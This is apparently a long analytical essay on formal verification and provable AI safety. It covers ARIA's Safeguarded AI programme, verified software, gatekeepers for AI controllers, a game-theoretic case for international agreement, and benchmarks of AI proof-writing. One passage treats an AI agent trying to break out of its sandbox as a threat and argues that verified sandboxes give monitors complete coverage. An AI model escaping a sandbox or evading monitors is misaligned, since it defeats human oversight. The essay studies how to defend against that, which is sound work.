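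Rob McHenry of DARPA has argued that formal methods and language models together could "virtually eliminate software vulnerabilities" in critical infrastructure. Runtime Verification, which sells formal verification, cites this claim in *AI is making software harder to secure*, but the article also explains why it is optimistic. Many vulnerabilities come from unwritten assumptions about how components fit together. Writing a specification can reveal these assumptions, but only if the people writing it think to ask about them.

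The weakest step in the argument is from fewer flaws to less damage, because it fails whenever the attacker has another way in. Anthropic warns that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in most software. Verified code could stop such an attack if the proofs rule out the bug it exploits, but it would not stop an attacker who uses a stolen password or a badly configured server. An organisation that neglects available updates would probably not install the verified version either.

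The case for proofs is stronger when a flaw becomes known before a fix is available. Suppose news leaks of a critical flaw in a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. Until the language's maintainers release a fix, even a careful website owner can do little except take the site offline.

A proof could have prevented this emergency, depending on the kind of flaw. If the flaw was a memory error, a no-crash proof covering the affected code would have ruled it out before anyone installed the software. But an interpreter, the program that runs code written in such a language, can also run a command it should have rejected, without crashing. Ruling that out requires a specification of which commands an outsider may give, and writing one would be a big job for an old and large language. It may be manageable for new and smaller languages, since Claude has written an interpreter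 in Rust for a subset of Python and worked on it with Verus, a verification tool.

Defenders can also use AI to look for flaws, as the Mythos Preview scans show, so the benefit of a proof should be measured against what good bug-finding tools already achieve. Every newly discovered flaw gives attackers a chance to exploit it between the first leak and the last update. Attackers never get that chance with the flaws a proof rules out, because those flaws never exist in the software.

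The benefit varies widely between systems. The table gives invented numbers for an ordinary company and for a well-guarded server that stores model weights.

| | Ordinary company | Server with model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins that rely on a software flaw | 30% | 80% |
| Share of those flaws that the proofs exclude | 60% | 60% |
| Chance that the owner has installed the verified software | 25% | 100% |
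| Chance that a blocked attacker finds no other way in | 40% | 80% |
| Break-ins prevented | 1.8% | 38% |

The last row is the product of the other four. The proofs are equally good in both columns, but the share of break-ins they prevent is about twenty times as large at the server as at the ordinary company. The server's owner has already made passwords hard to steal and restricted what staff can copy, so a software flaw is one of the few ways left to break in. For the ordinary company, starting with better passwords would cost much less.

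Verified software is therefore better suited to preventing the theft of model weights than the average break-in, but it wouldn't stop someone with legitimate access. Meta's language model, for example, leaked just after the company had given researchers permission to use it, so a verified server would have released the weights as designed.

Preventing the theft of a model also gains only limited time. If a rival is six months behind and could catch up at once by stealing the model, preventing the theft gains at most six months. Those months could be valuable if developers and governments use them to prepare, but they don't help if the danger comes from the model's own developer or from a model whose weights anyone can download.

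### Whether secure software is AI safety work

There are good reasons for Hatfield-Dodds's first reaction, that better software security is welcome but not really an AI safety agenda. A verified file-reading library doesn't make a powerful AI honest or show whether it is. Even if the software around an AI is perfect, the AI can cause harm through what it persuades people to do or through work that its operators asked for.

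Companies may do some of this work without money from safety foundations. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft are already paying for verified software and have commercial reasons to do so. If a safety foundation pays for a proof that Microsoft would have produced the following year, the funding adds only one year of protection.

The methods can help attackers too. Chaudhuri and colleagues' agents proved that the versions with restored bugs were insecure. Someone who used a similar system on an unpatched product might learn where to attack it. Defenders have an advantage because they can run the tools before release, but that doesn't help owners of software that came out ten years ago.

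*From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a plan for a research programme on verified software, lists the systems that train, evaluate and run AI models among its possible targets, because they are fast becoming critical infrastructure. It also lists proof checkers. As AI produces more of the world's proofs, a bug in a checker becomes a way to get false proofs accepted, so every later guarantee depends on verifying the checkers. ARIA, whose Safeguarded AI programme has turned towards cybersecurity, is another funder that sees a connection between verified software and AI safety.

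Little Bird suggests a more direct link. Developers commonly run AI agents in a sandbox, a restricted environment meant to isolate them from other systems. An agent trying to break out of a sandbox is in much the same position as the red team in the camera's partition. It controls a program inside the barrier and can look for flaws for as long as it has. A verified barrier doesn't depend on the agent's motives or on anyone's ability to detect them, which is what makes provable safety attractive.

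The comparison has a limit. A camera needs very little contact with the rest of a helicopter, while an AI agent is useful because people let it send messages, run programs and change files. seL4 would allow whatever its configuration permits, so a verified sandbox can guarantee that an agent acts only through approved channels, but not that its actions through them are harmless. That guarantee is still useful because it gives monitors a complete list of places to watch, which no one can provide for a sandbox that might leak anywhere.

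Whether this work counts as "AI safety" matters mainly to funders with an AI safety budget, and for them the label matters less than which software is verified. A verified sandbox, weight-storage system or DNA-synthesiser controller blocks a specific path to serious harm from AI. Verified software for online shops would reduce crime, but its effect on catastrophic risk would be hard to detect.

### From a finished proof to a protected system

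*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists three barriers to verified software. Suitable tools may not exist, using them may cost too much, and people may not adopt the result. AI is lowering the cost quickly and can help build tools. It has much less influence on adoption, which depends on purchasing cycles, safety certificates and whether anyone is responsible for the equipment.

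Adoption is fastest where one company controls both the code and the updates. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes new cryptographic code with proofs that it correctly implements two standards, the SHA-3 hash function and the post-quantum method ML-KEM. Windows and Azure Linux already use the verified code, according to Microsoft Research, so their users benefit without having to choose it or know about it.

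Even then, a proof has to be updated when the program changes. According to a slide presentation from the makers of Lean (2026), earlier attempts to verify whole programs with an automated tool called Z3 struggled because small edits to the code broke the proofs. Microsoft now has AI agents write and maintain the proofs, which should reduce this burden. Proofs about machine code are especially sensitive, because compiling the same source code with different settings produces different instructions, which need a new proof. Proofs about source code remain valid after recompilation, but they apply to the compiled program only if the compiler is correct.

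Software takes longer to update when its owners must install the updates themselves. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm disrupted hospitals across England through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. The fix was free and took minutes to install on an ordinary computer. But a hospital may be unable to install it on a scanner whose manufacturer has certified only the old version, and the manufacturers of some products no longer exist.

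Physical infrastructure changes even more slowly. Suppose that industrial controllers last 15 years and operators replace them at a steady rate. If every new controller from today had verified software, 13% of controllers in use would have it after two years and 33% after five. A better proof tool would not change those percentages. Replacing equipment early would raise them, but a water company would have to pay for the new controllers, test them and perhaps shut down part of a plant during installation.

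To get around this, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* proposes verified components that operators can add to existing systems at the network boundary. One such device could check every message from the internet to a treatment plant's old controllers and pass on only those in the correct format and within a permitted range. The controllers would still have their flaws, but malformed messages from the internet would no longer reach them. Installing one device might take weeks, and it could protect a hundred controllers.

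Someone who knows the plant would still have to write the specification. If the permitted range for a chlorine pump is too wide, the device will pass on a command for a dangerous dose from an attacker with a stolen password. If the range is too narrow, operators will be unable to respond to real contamination and will probably switch the device off. The device also protects only the connection it sits on, so a technician who plugs an infected laptop directly into a controller bypasses it.

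## AI under guarantee in narrow domains, and the UK's Safeguarded AI programme

Verified software can keep an attacker out of the computers that run a power grid, but somebody still has to decide which power stations should run. In a narrow-domain deployment, an AI system makes those decisions under a guarantee about their effects. Of the early results provable-safety research could produce, this comes closest to the full programme, because it needs a world model, a specification, a verifier and a gatekeeper that work together, though only for one task.

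### An AI that balances a grid

Electricity supply and demand on a grid have to match from second to second, so operators keep power stations and batteries in reserve. Suppose an AI schedules the reserve for one evening. The numbers in this example are invented.

1. The world model sets out what could go wrong. Demand could be up to 600 megawatts above the forecast, wind power could be up to 900 below it, and the largest power station, which supplies 1,200, could fail.
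2. The specification requires the reserve to cover all of this at once for an hour, which is long enough to start slower power stations.
3. The AI proposes a schedule with 2,500 megawatts in reserve.
4. The verifier finds a counterexample. In the worst case the grid would need 2,700 megawatts, so it would be 200 short.
5. The AI adds a battery that can supply 300 megawatts for an hour. The verifier can now prove that the schedule meets the specification, and the gatekeeper passes it on.

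An operator using a rule of thumb might have kept 3,500 megawatts in reserve. If reserve costs £10 per megawatt per hour, holding 700 megawatts less saves about £61 million a year. Operators already have good software for scheduling large power stations, so the savings would come mostly from problems too big for that software, such as coordinating millions of home batteries and car chargers.

*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for ARIA's programme, proposed that frontier AI models do most of the work of building such a system. Some would write the world model and specification with engineers, and others would search for proofs. A training process would also turn a powerful model into a controller that is easier to verify. People would still have to audit the world model, because every proof assumes it is true.

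Engineers could verify the controller in advance, but the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of devices. A hundred devices that are each either on or off have about 10³⁰ combinations. Engineers can avoid checking most of these by checking each action the controller proposes as the grid runs, provided that the grid has a backup controller, as in the Simplex designs.

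Dalrymple's example of a specification is more demanding than a limit on a power line. It caps the probability that the AI harms somebody who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. On a grid, doing nothing could mean keeping the conventional schedule. If a storm would have cut off a village under either schedule, the AI has not violated the specification. But nobody can observe what would have happened under the unused schedule, so the verifier has to rely on the world model for that as well.

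### Which domains suit the method

ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2024), lists the conditions that a domain should meet for an early demonstration. Scientists should already understand the system and be able to measure it, so that the main difficulty is how many interacting parts it has. Small errors in measuring its present state should not make prediction hopeless. The domain also needs an existing method to compare the AI with, and a family of problems that ranges from trivial to beyond the state of the art. Unreliability should be the obstacle to using AI there, and full deployment should be worth billions of pounds.

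A power grid meets all of these conditions. Its physics is well understood and its operators measure it constantly. Engineers can begin with two generators and work up to a whole country's grid.

A grid also depends on what people do, but mostly in aggregate. Suppose a million homes use one kilowatt each on average, with a standard deviation of one kilowatt. A forecast for a single home will typically be wrong by about 100%. If the homes vary independently, their total use averages 1,000 megawatts with a standard deviation of only one megawatt, or 0.1%. They don't vary quite independently, since many people put the kettle on at half-time in a big football match, but an engineer can add the match to the model.

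This kind of averaging doesn't help with one person. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything each person might do and checking the specification against all of it. That works if the list is short, as it is for a driver on a motorway, who can brake, accelerate or change lanes. But someone reading a chatbot's answer can do almost anything with it, so a cautious verifier would block nearly every answer. For example, an explanation of how locks fail might help a locksmith or a burglar, and the chatbot may be unable to tell which one is asking. Open conversation therefore fails ARIA's conditions on understanding and measurement before anyone tries to write the specification.

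ARIA's list of possible domains included some that fit its conditions badly, such as designing a curriculum for an individual pupil and predicting the weather, the standard example of a system in which small errors grow until a forecast is useless. In 2026 the agency proposed the weaker goal of verifying that scientific models of this kind are consistent rather than correct. A consistent model can still be wrong, but this check could expose contradictions between two parts of a climate model.

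Drug supply chains lie in between. Ink & Switch, a research lab that works on the programme's user interfaces, gives the example of a pandemic that sharply raises demand for a vaccine while a factory is short of workers and refrigerated transport is scarce. A sensible decision at one site can cause a shortage several steps down the chain. A specification might require that no region run out of a critical medicine. Software can model stocks, factories and lorries, but the behaviour of a few large buyers and governments is harder to model because it doesn't average out as household electricity use does.

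### Saving money and winning agreement

ARIA (2025) expected a successful demonstration to show that AI under guarantee can bring economic benefits in safety-critical work, and to lead other researchers around the world to repeat and extend the result.

The economic case for guaranteed AI is easy to see in power grids. The University of Oxford's SAGEflex project is developing AI to coordinate small devices such as batteries and chargers. According to the Power Systems Architecture Lab's *ARIA SAGEflex*, AI controllers that learn to work together by trial and error could do this on a large scale, but grid operators have not adopted them because they lack safety guarantees. It cites an International Energy Agency estimate that smart flexibility could save $270 billion in grid reinforcement worldwide by 2040. That figure covers every kind of flexibility, much of which may not need proofs. Researchers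 with a grant to produce guarantees also have a reason to emphasise how badly operators need them.

Dalrymple's larger hope was that a demonstration would help create a worldwide scientific consensus on four points:

- Researchers can find a way to use frontier AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees.
- Such systems could eventually defend humanity against rogue AI.
- This would take less than 15 years.
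- In the meantime, the systems would provide more than 5% of the economic value of unconstrained AI.

Countries and companies might then agree to use powerful AI only in this way until the defences were ready. Dalrymple supports the argument with a game between two players. Each can race ahead with unconstrained AI or accept guarantees for T years. A player who waits keeps a share α of the value of unconstrained AI:

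α = α₀(1 − γᵀ) + γᵀ

Here α₀ is the share available during the wait, and γ is 1/1.0533, the yearly discount factor at an interest rate of 5.33%. The table applies the formula to Dalrymple's figures.

| Situation | Wait (T) | Share of value during the wait (α₀) | Share kept overall (α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people believed in 2024 | 30 years | 3% | 23% |
| What they would believe after a successful programme | 13 years | 6% | 54% |
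| What would actually be true after a successful programme | 10 years | 17% | 66% |

Dalrymple estimates a 50% chance that unconstrained AI causes an accident that destroys everything of value. A player who races against a careful rival is almost sure to win, so the expected value of racing is about 50%. If AI under guarantee carries little risk, both players do better by waiting whenever α is above roughly 50%. On these numbers, a successful programme would raise α from 23% to 54%, just enough for an agreement to hold.

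Even then, a player who expects the other to race does better by racing too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together and will each go after a hare instead if they doubt the other. The players therefore need a way to check on each other. Dalrymple hoped that ARIA's tools would eventually let countries do this by verifying proofs about each other's AI systems.

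This result depends heavily on the assumed 50% chance of an accident. A government that puts the risk at 20% would expect 80% from racing, more than waiting offers in any row of the table. A well-run grid could show that guarantees are practical and profitable, but it would not be evidence of how dangerous unconstrained AI is. So the demonstration could persuade only players who were already very worried.

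An electricity company needs only its regulator's approval to start saving money, but for the demonstration to restrain powerful AI, other researchers would have to repeat it, and governments would have to accept the conclusion, negotiate an agreement and find ways to enforce it. The wait of ten years or more would begin only after that. ARIA's most ambitious goal was for one operator to be using such a system by 2028, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project now expect superhuman AI researchers in 2027.

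### The £59 million programme

Safeguarded AI is the largest test so far of whether this can work. ARIA launched it in 2024 with £59 million and planned to run it for about four years. Dalrymple designed each part to answer a doubt about the approach.

| Part of the 2024 plan | Doubt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for writing models and specifications and for checking proofs | Nobody can formally specify real-world safety | Continues, with more money and wider aims |
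| Machine learning (£18m) | AI that provably meets a specification can't compete economically | ARIA stopped it in November 2025 |
| Applications, first phase (£5.4m) | Nobody would use such AI | Continued to its planned end |
| Applications, second phase (£8.4m) | Nobody would use such AI | ARIA cancelled it in 2026 |

Dalrymple expected the programme to be valuable if any one part succeeded, but thought that all the parts had to succeed to show a path to safe transformative AI. In the terms used earlier, the payoff has an additive component and a large bonus at completion.

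The machine-learning team was to work under tight security. Dalrymple thought its results would make AI accidents less likely but could also make misuse much easier, since a general method for making an AI meet a specification would work for harmful specifications too.

ARIA left verified software out of the 2024 applications call and asked instead for work in physical domains such as energy, transport and medicine. It considered software well suited to a simple kind of gatekeeper, but its mission was to change what people think is possible, and AI researchers already accepted that verified software was possible and valuable.

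### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA dropped the machine-learning part of the programme first. In ARIA's November 2025 interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, Dalrymple recalled telling colleagues that they would probably choose none of the applicants. Each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than Dalrymple expected, so a dedicated team seemed much less useful than before. ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop, the chief executive agreed, and ARIA redirected the £18 million to the tools.

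The expectation behind this decision has held up well for software. Within a year, general-purpose AI agents were producing machine-checked proofs about widely used libraries and about Signal's encryption. But the cancelled team would also have trained controllers for physical systems and helped experts model those systems. AI companies have less commercial reason to develop these skills than to improve at coding, and the software proofs of 2026 give little evidence about whether they will.

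In early 2026, ARIA also cancelled the second phase of applications, in which two to four teams would have turned their early work into products. On the programme's main page, *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA says it did so because events had disproved one of its assumptions, that dangerous AI might not become openly available. The demonstrations were supposed to present a much safer alternative to offering a powerful model through a general chat service. A government could require every company to use this alternative if only a few had such models, but if anyone can download one, many people will run it without a gatekeeper, however well the demonstration goes.

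Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. In the new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann wrote that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme would concentrate on making society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Dalrymple had already given two reasons for that choice. First, if AI was going to change society sooner, the programme needed results sooner, and researchers can test and improve software much faster than physical systems. Second, power grids, water systems and air traffic control now send data over the internet that used to travel on dedicated wires, which exposes them to attackers.

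Ammann has not ruled out physical applications. The new thesis keeps energy, transport and medical devices as later targets and raises the possibility of another applications call in 2027. But the programme is due to end in December 2027, so a team that began that year would have less than a year to deploy a guaranteed controller on a real power grid.

### What the money has produced

The first-phase teams were preparing for deployment, and ARIA asked them for test problems, data, draft specifications and a plausible route to customers. One team, led by the start-up HASH, studied drug supply chains. According to ARIA, the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply-chain processes and identified the most promising uses for AI under guarantee. HASH also created realistic artificial data, which lets researchers test methods without a company's confidential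 records.

HASH is working with industrial partners to build on this useful groundwork. But neither ARIA nor HASH reports that any drug company has put an AI in charge of anything under a guarantee. If all other work on provable safety stopped, the models and interviews might still help somebody plan deliveries, but they would not reduce the risk from powerful AI.

The tools are further along in theory than in practice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists 22 theory projects, seven of them closed. Capucci and Myers, whose rule for combining guarantees appeared earlier, each lead one of the 22. The intended users include teams of AI agents, which would store models and proofs in a shared database that accepts a theorem only after checking its proof.

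The cybersecurity work has produced the fewest results so far. ARIA's May call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), offered £20 million for three to six "Blue Teams", which build and verify critical software, and one independent "Red Team", which attacks it. In each eight-week cycle, the Blue Teams spend six weeks building and proving, the Red Team attacks for a week with a full view of their work, and all the teams then spend a week learning from the results and choosing a harder target. A team that started on schedule on 1 September 2026 could complete eight cycles before the funding ends in November 2027. This process should produce better evidence than a proof alone, because the Red Team can look for attacks that the specifications left out.

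Applications closed on 1 July, and ARIA planned to inform the winners by the end of that month. It has not yet named any publicly, and its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, still promises to announce them "in the coming months". According to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a second round closed on 31 October, with decisions due on 30 November, and the agency may fund nobody in a given round.

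### Did the programme keep its value?

People who expect early results from provable-safety research can take some encouragement from this history. ARIA lost two parts of its plan, worth about 45% of the budget, and the rest carried on. The contracts for the tools did not change, the first-phase teams finished their work, and the £18 million was redirected. The tools are still useful without the machine-learning work because they can help to verify a firewall. If the parts had been useless without one another, stopping that work would have wasted everything spent on the tools.

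The less encouraging reading is that ARIA dropped the parts of the programme aimed at dangerous AI. Under the 2024 plan, ARIA would have developed and demonstrated a way to keep a powerful AI within proved limits, then tried to persuade the world to require it. The 2026 plan protects software from attackers, some of whom will use powerful AI, but puts no limits on the AI itself. Ammann lists whether frontier models will remain "reasonably steerable through 2030" as an open question. The gatekeepers in the original plan were supposed to make that question less important, but the new plan depends on others to answer it.

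ARIA cancelled the second phase because it wanted the demonstration mainly for its effect on how people deploy powerful AI, and it no longer expected that effect to come in time. The direct economic benefit was not enough reason to continue, even though an AI that balances a grid under guarantee would save just as much money if downloadable models were everywhere, and might be even more welcome then.

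It is also unclear what ARIA now adds. In 2024 it set verified software aside because others already saw its value. Two years later it made verified software its main application, just as Anthropic, Google and Microsoft were investing heavily in it. Ammann argues that earlier projects such as DARPA's showed what was possible, but only on a small scale, and that AI can now make verified software practical on a large one. That is a good reason to do the work, but not necessarily a reason for ARIA to pay for it. ARIA's money is most likely to matter where the companies have less to gain, such as in devices that protect old water-treatment controllers or in independent attacks on the finished software.

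In one respect the change was smaller than it looks, because Dalrymple's 2024 plan already included building society's resilience to rogue AI, and Ammann still hopes that successful projects will change what engineers and governments believe is achievable. Ammann expects this influence to build slowly but last. That would be valuable in a long window but too slow in a short one, which was also the problem with the consensus it replaced.

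On balance, the programme's parts were separable, but what survived mostly offers a different kind of value from the original aim. ARIA can still reduce the damage people do by using AI to attack software. It has largely stopped trying, at least until 2027, to show that powerful AI can run part of the physical world under guarantee.

### A bet on an unpickable lock

Physical guarantees are also the subject of a bet. In their 2024 list of useful projects, Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed designing a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody can pick it. Hatfield-Dodds called it a great proposal but predicted that nobody would try it or that the attempt would fail, and offered to bet up to $10,000 against $1,000. Goldhaber accepted.

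A lock is one of the narrowest physical domains, with few moving parts and well-understood mechanics. In an ordinary lock, the parts that sense the key's shape also check whether it is right, so a picker can feel when each pin reaches the correct height. Omohundro suggested separating the two functions, so that nothing an attacker can reach reveals anything about the correct key. Writing the specification is harder, because someone has to decide, for example, whether an electronic key with adjustable teeth and pressure sensors counts as a pick.

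Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet at the end of 2026 unless by then there is a formally verified lock design, a proof that nobody can pick the lock mechanically, and at least three consistent copies. The design must allow at least a thousand different keys, and lock-pickers must be able to study it in advance. If such a lock exists, experts have until the end of 2027 to open it. Goldhaber wins if they make credible attempts and fail, and Hatfield-Dodds wins if one of them succeeds. If nobody makes a credible attempt, or it is unclear whether anyone really made the locks, each gives half of their stake to charity. A member of the team that runs the forum where they made the bet will settle disputes.

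Goldhaber has since put the chance of winning below 10%, because no relevant physical project had started in the previous six months. At odds of ten to one, the break-even chance is about 9%. Hatfield-Dodds also wins if nobody tries to build the lock, so a Hatfield-Dodds win would be good evidence that few people are working on physical guarantees, but only weak evidence that such guarantees are impossible.

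## Whether AI that writes proofs can finish the programme in time

Goldhaber has not conceded the bet on the lock, because AI might still speed up the work enough to win it. Supporters of provable safety have the same hope for the whole programme. If AI does most of the proving, even an all-or-nothing programme could be finished within a short window, and its early results would matter much less.

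A commenter on Goldhaber and Omohundro's 2024 post expected the work to take at least a "5-10-year Manhattan project", even with powerful AI assistance. The post cited a forecast of human-level AI by 2027 and superhuman AI a year or two later. Omohundro replied that if AI improves that fast, it will also do most of the work, as long as people know what they want it to accomplish. The commenter accepted this but expected the main delays to come from getting programmers to change their habits and from replacing large parts of the existing infrastructure, much of it physical.

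### How much a faster prover speeds up the whole

Suppose the programme would take 100 months without AI, 60 of them spent finding proofs. If AI makes finding proofs 30 times faster, those 60 months become 2. The other work still takes 40 months, so the programme takes 42 months, about 2.4 times faster than without AI. Even if finding proofs took no time, the programme would take 40 months, only 2.5 times faster. If AI makes finding proofs 30 times faster and the other work five times faster, the other work takes 8 months and the whole programme takes 10.

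The general rule is a version of Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to work out how much a faster part speeds up a whole machine:

Overall speed-up = 1 / (p/s + (1 − p)/r)

Here p is the share of the time that goes on proofs, s is the speed-up in proving, and r is the speed-up in everything else.

In the earlier example with windows of 2, 5 and 12 years, an all-or-nothing programme that finished in year 8 had an expected value of 20. If the programme took 42 months, it would also be ready in the five-year window, and its expected value would be 50. If it took 10 months, it would be ready in all three windows and worth the full 100. Omohundro's reply therefore works much better if AI speeds up everything than if it speeds up only the proofs.

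The 60% is also an assumption. Proofs take up a large part of the effort in verified software, where the program is already precisely defined. They could be a much smaller part of a programme that has to model the physical world. If proofs were 20% of the work, finding them 30 times faster would make the whole programme only 1.24 times faster.

The remaining work is of four kinds, and AI probably speeds them up by very different amounts. The numbers in this table are invented.

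| Work | Months without AI | Assumed speed-up | Months with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding proofs | 60 | 30 times | 2 |
| Writing specifications | 10 | 5 times | 2 |
| Modelling the world | 15 | 5 times | 3 |
| Physical testing | 5 | 1.25 times | 4 |
| Adoption | 10 | None | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 4.8 times | 21 |

Adoption's share of the programme's total time grows from a tenth to almost half. Ten months is an optimistic estimate for adoption, since industrial controllers can last 15 years. If adoption took five years, the programme would take 71 months even with all the other speed-ups, and would miss the five-year window.

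In the table, each kind of work starts when the previous one ends, but in practice they can overlap. Assume-guarantee reasoning also lets a hundred teams work on a hundred proofs at once, so a proof that takes a year need not hold up the rest.

### Finding proofs

A factor of 30 for proving is plausible, at least for software, since it lies within Philipp's rough estimate of a 20- to 40-fold saving in human effort. A presentation from Lean quotes Son Ho, who works on Microsoft's cryptographic library: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

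Progress in mathematics supports the same conclusion. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Chaudhuri, 2026) reports that an AI agent settled 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, at a few hundred dollars each. In *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art*, the AI company Logical Intelligence says that its system has solved 668 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of formally stated mathematical problems. Rival systems were solving less than 2% the summer before.

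Proving suits AI because a computer can immediately check whether an attempt has succeeded. This check also makes it possible to generate training data. The largest public collection of programs in Dafny, a language designed for verification, had fewer than 800 files. *FORMAL DISCO* (Poesia, Henniger and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to generate more than 100,000 verified programs in three languages. The agents sketched programs, repaired them until a verifier accepted them, and then extended them. An open model trained on these programs matched Claude 4.5 Opus on some verification tasks.

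Whole programs are harder to verify than single functions. Logical Intelligence's system scored 100% on Verina, a test of separate functions, but functions in real software depend on one another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 43 software repositories, the collections of files that make up a program or library. Thirty came from popular Python libraries and the rest from projects in verification languages. They included blockchain protocols, distributed systems and data structures. AI agents translated the repositories into Lean under human review.

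Each repository came with a fixed set of specifications, for a total of 2,705 across all repositories. One specification for a simple bank required a new account to start with a balance of zero. In the main test, the agent had 90 minutes to write every function and prove that its code met every specification. A repository counted as solved only if every specification was proved, since any unproved one could leave a bug undetected.

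| Agent's model | Repositories solved, writing code and proofs | Repositories solved, proofs only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, very high reasoning effort | 27 of 43 | 25 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 10 |
| GPT-5.5, default effort | 2 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2 | 2 |

The best agent proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but finished only 63% of the repositories. Its failures were concentrated in the hardest repositories. Nine of the 16 it left unfinished had more than ten specifications still to prove, often because those specifications all depended on the same few facts, which the agent had not discovered. If failures had been independent and equally likely for every specification, the agent would have finished an average repository, which has 63 specifications, about once in 5,000 tries.

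Proofs that rested on long chains of intermediate results were the hardest. Ye and colleagues measured the length of these chains in the best agent's solutions. The other runs succeeded 84% of the time on specifications that the best agent had proved without intermediate results, and 51% of the time on those where it had used a chain of four or more. This matters for the full programme because a proof about a powerful AI's effects on the world would presumably need very long chains.

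These scores are already out of date as a measure of what AI can do. Ye and colleagues did not test GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which are stronger than any model in the table. GPT-5.5 solved 27 repositories instead of 2 when only its reasoning effort was increased, so a longer time limit might help too. The best agent wrote about a thousand lines of proof in a typical run. The later proofs about Signal, announced by Kohli and Chaudhuri, and about Anthropic's 123 libraries ran to millions of lines, though they took more time and some human guidance. AI can evidently finish much larger proofs than *Vero* required, but probably not yet for every program someone might choose.

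### Writing specifications

Tolmach and Klaus (2026), two employees of Runtime Verification, argue in *The proof is in the spec* that the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models because proofs have become easier to produce. Their company sells help with both specifications and models, but independent tests support their argument.

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest website. The agents had to write a formal specification for each problem, not solve it. One part of the specification defines which inputs are valid, and the other defines which outputs are correct for each input.

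Agarwal and colleagues explain the possible mistakes with a simple task, finding the first position of a number in a sorted list. In the list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the first 20 is at position 1, because programmers count from zero. A specification can go wrong in four ways:

- It accepts a list that is not sorted.
- It rejects a valid list because a number appears twice.
- It accepts position 3, which also holds a 20 but is not the first.
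- It rejects the answer "not found" when the number is missing.

For a gatekeeper, accepting too much can let a dangerous action through, while rejecting too much usually costs only some performance.

To find such mistakes automatically, Agarwal and colleagues turned each specification into a program and ran it on cases with known answers. These cases came from the contests' official tests and from "hacks", inputs that contestants had designed to break one another's solutions. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote specifications that passed every test for 77.8% of the problems, compared with 51–58% for the other leading models and 21–26% for open models. The models often failed to specify problems for which they could write correct code. The true rates may be lower, because the scores kept falling as the researchers added more tests.

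Newer models would probably do better on this benchmark too, but they still make many errors on harder material. *Turing Agent* (Hu, 2026) describes a system that translates research in theoretical computer science into Lean. In November 2026 it produced faithful statements about 57–62% of the time with two Chinese models, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. It also completed formal proofs of three results from a collection that OpenAI released in October, one of which needed about a hundred intermediate claims. The system could therefore complete very long proofs but still mistranslated many statements.

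Tolmach and Klaus give an example of how a mistranslation can turn a false statement into a provable one. If 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² is 9 × 5, or 45. Researchers gave an AI the false claim that it is 51. The AI translated the claim into Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean would accept a proof that the answer is 51. All the specially trained translation models in the study made changes of this kind without flagging them, and those best at translating true statements made the most.

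OpenAI's October collection had 722 papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) warns that AI-generated code needs further tests before anyone relies on it, and that nobody had yet run these tests systematically on many of the papers. Mathematicians at least begin with a precise statement in their own language, whereas someone who wants to specify harm has only an informal idea, without official test cases or contestants who have spent years looking for exceptions.

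Some specifications are hard to write because they concern everything outside the program. A commenter on Dickson's post contrasted proving that a program resists attack with proving that it is no threat to others. For the first, a programmer can describe what the program should do and show that it does nothing else. For the second, the programmer would have to show that no sequence of innocent-looking messages from the program triggers an unknown bug in an old database server somewhere on the internet. The proof would need a model of that server and of every other system the program might contact. Verifying the servers would make this easier, but the guarantee would then depend on all their owners adopting verified software.

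### Modelling the world

Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would help with proofs but would not give decisive help with modelling until it was superintelligent, which would be too late to protect anyone from the first superintelligent systems. Dickson defines human-level AI as a computer version of a human expert. Human experts have already spent millions of hours on physics, biological models and brain scans without coming close to the models that provable safety needs, so Dickson doubts that even several orders of magnitude more experts would make a disruptive difference in the near term.

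The failure of experts so far is weak evidence that many more experts would also fail. Ten million hours of work would take 10,000 AI agents about six weeks if they worked round the clock and could divide it among themselves. Where modelling is slow because it needs a lot of skilled labour, human-level AI could make it much faster. The argument is stronger where the necessary measurements are missing. More experts at computers would not produce a map of a human brain, because somebody still has to slice and scan the tissue.

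Ammann replies in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a model can support a guarantee without being exact, as long as it errs on the side of caution. Ammann applies this to Dickson's example of a new virus. To guarantee that the virus cannot infect people, researchers could check whether any of its proteins would help it enter a human cell by interacting with a protein on the cell's surface. They would not need to simulate a body for years. If the virus makes 30 proteins and human cells display 5,000 kinds, there are 150,000 pairs to check. Some viruses, such as HIV, use two surface proteins together, so the model would also have to cover combinations.

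A test like this would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann accepts that the full biological defence built on it is beyond current abilities. But the test poses a far smaller problem than Dickson's version does. Most of the difficulty is in predicting that two proteins will not interact, and laboratories can study how reliable such predictions are.

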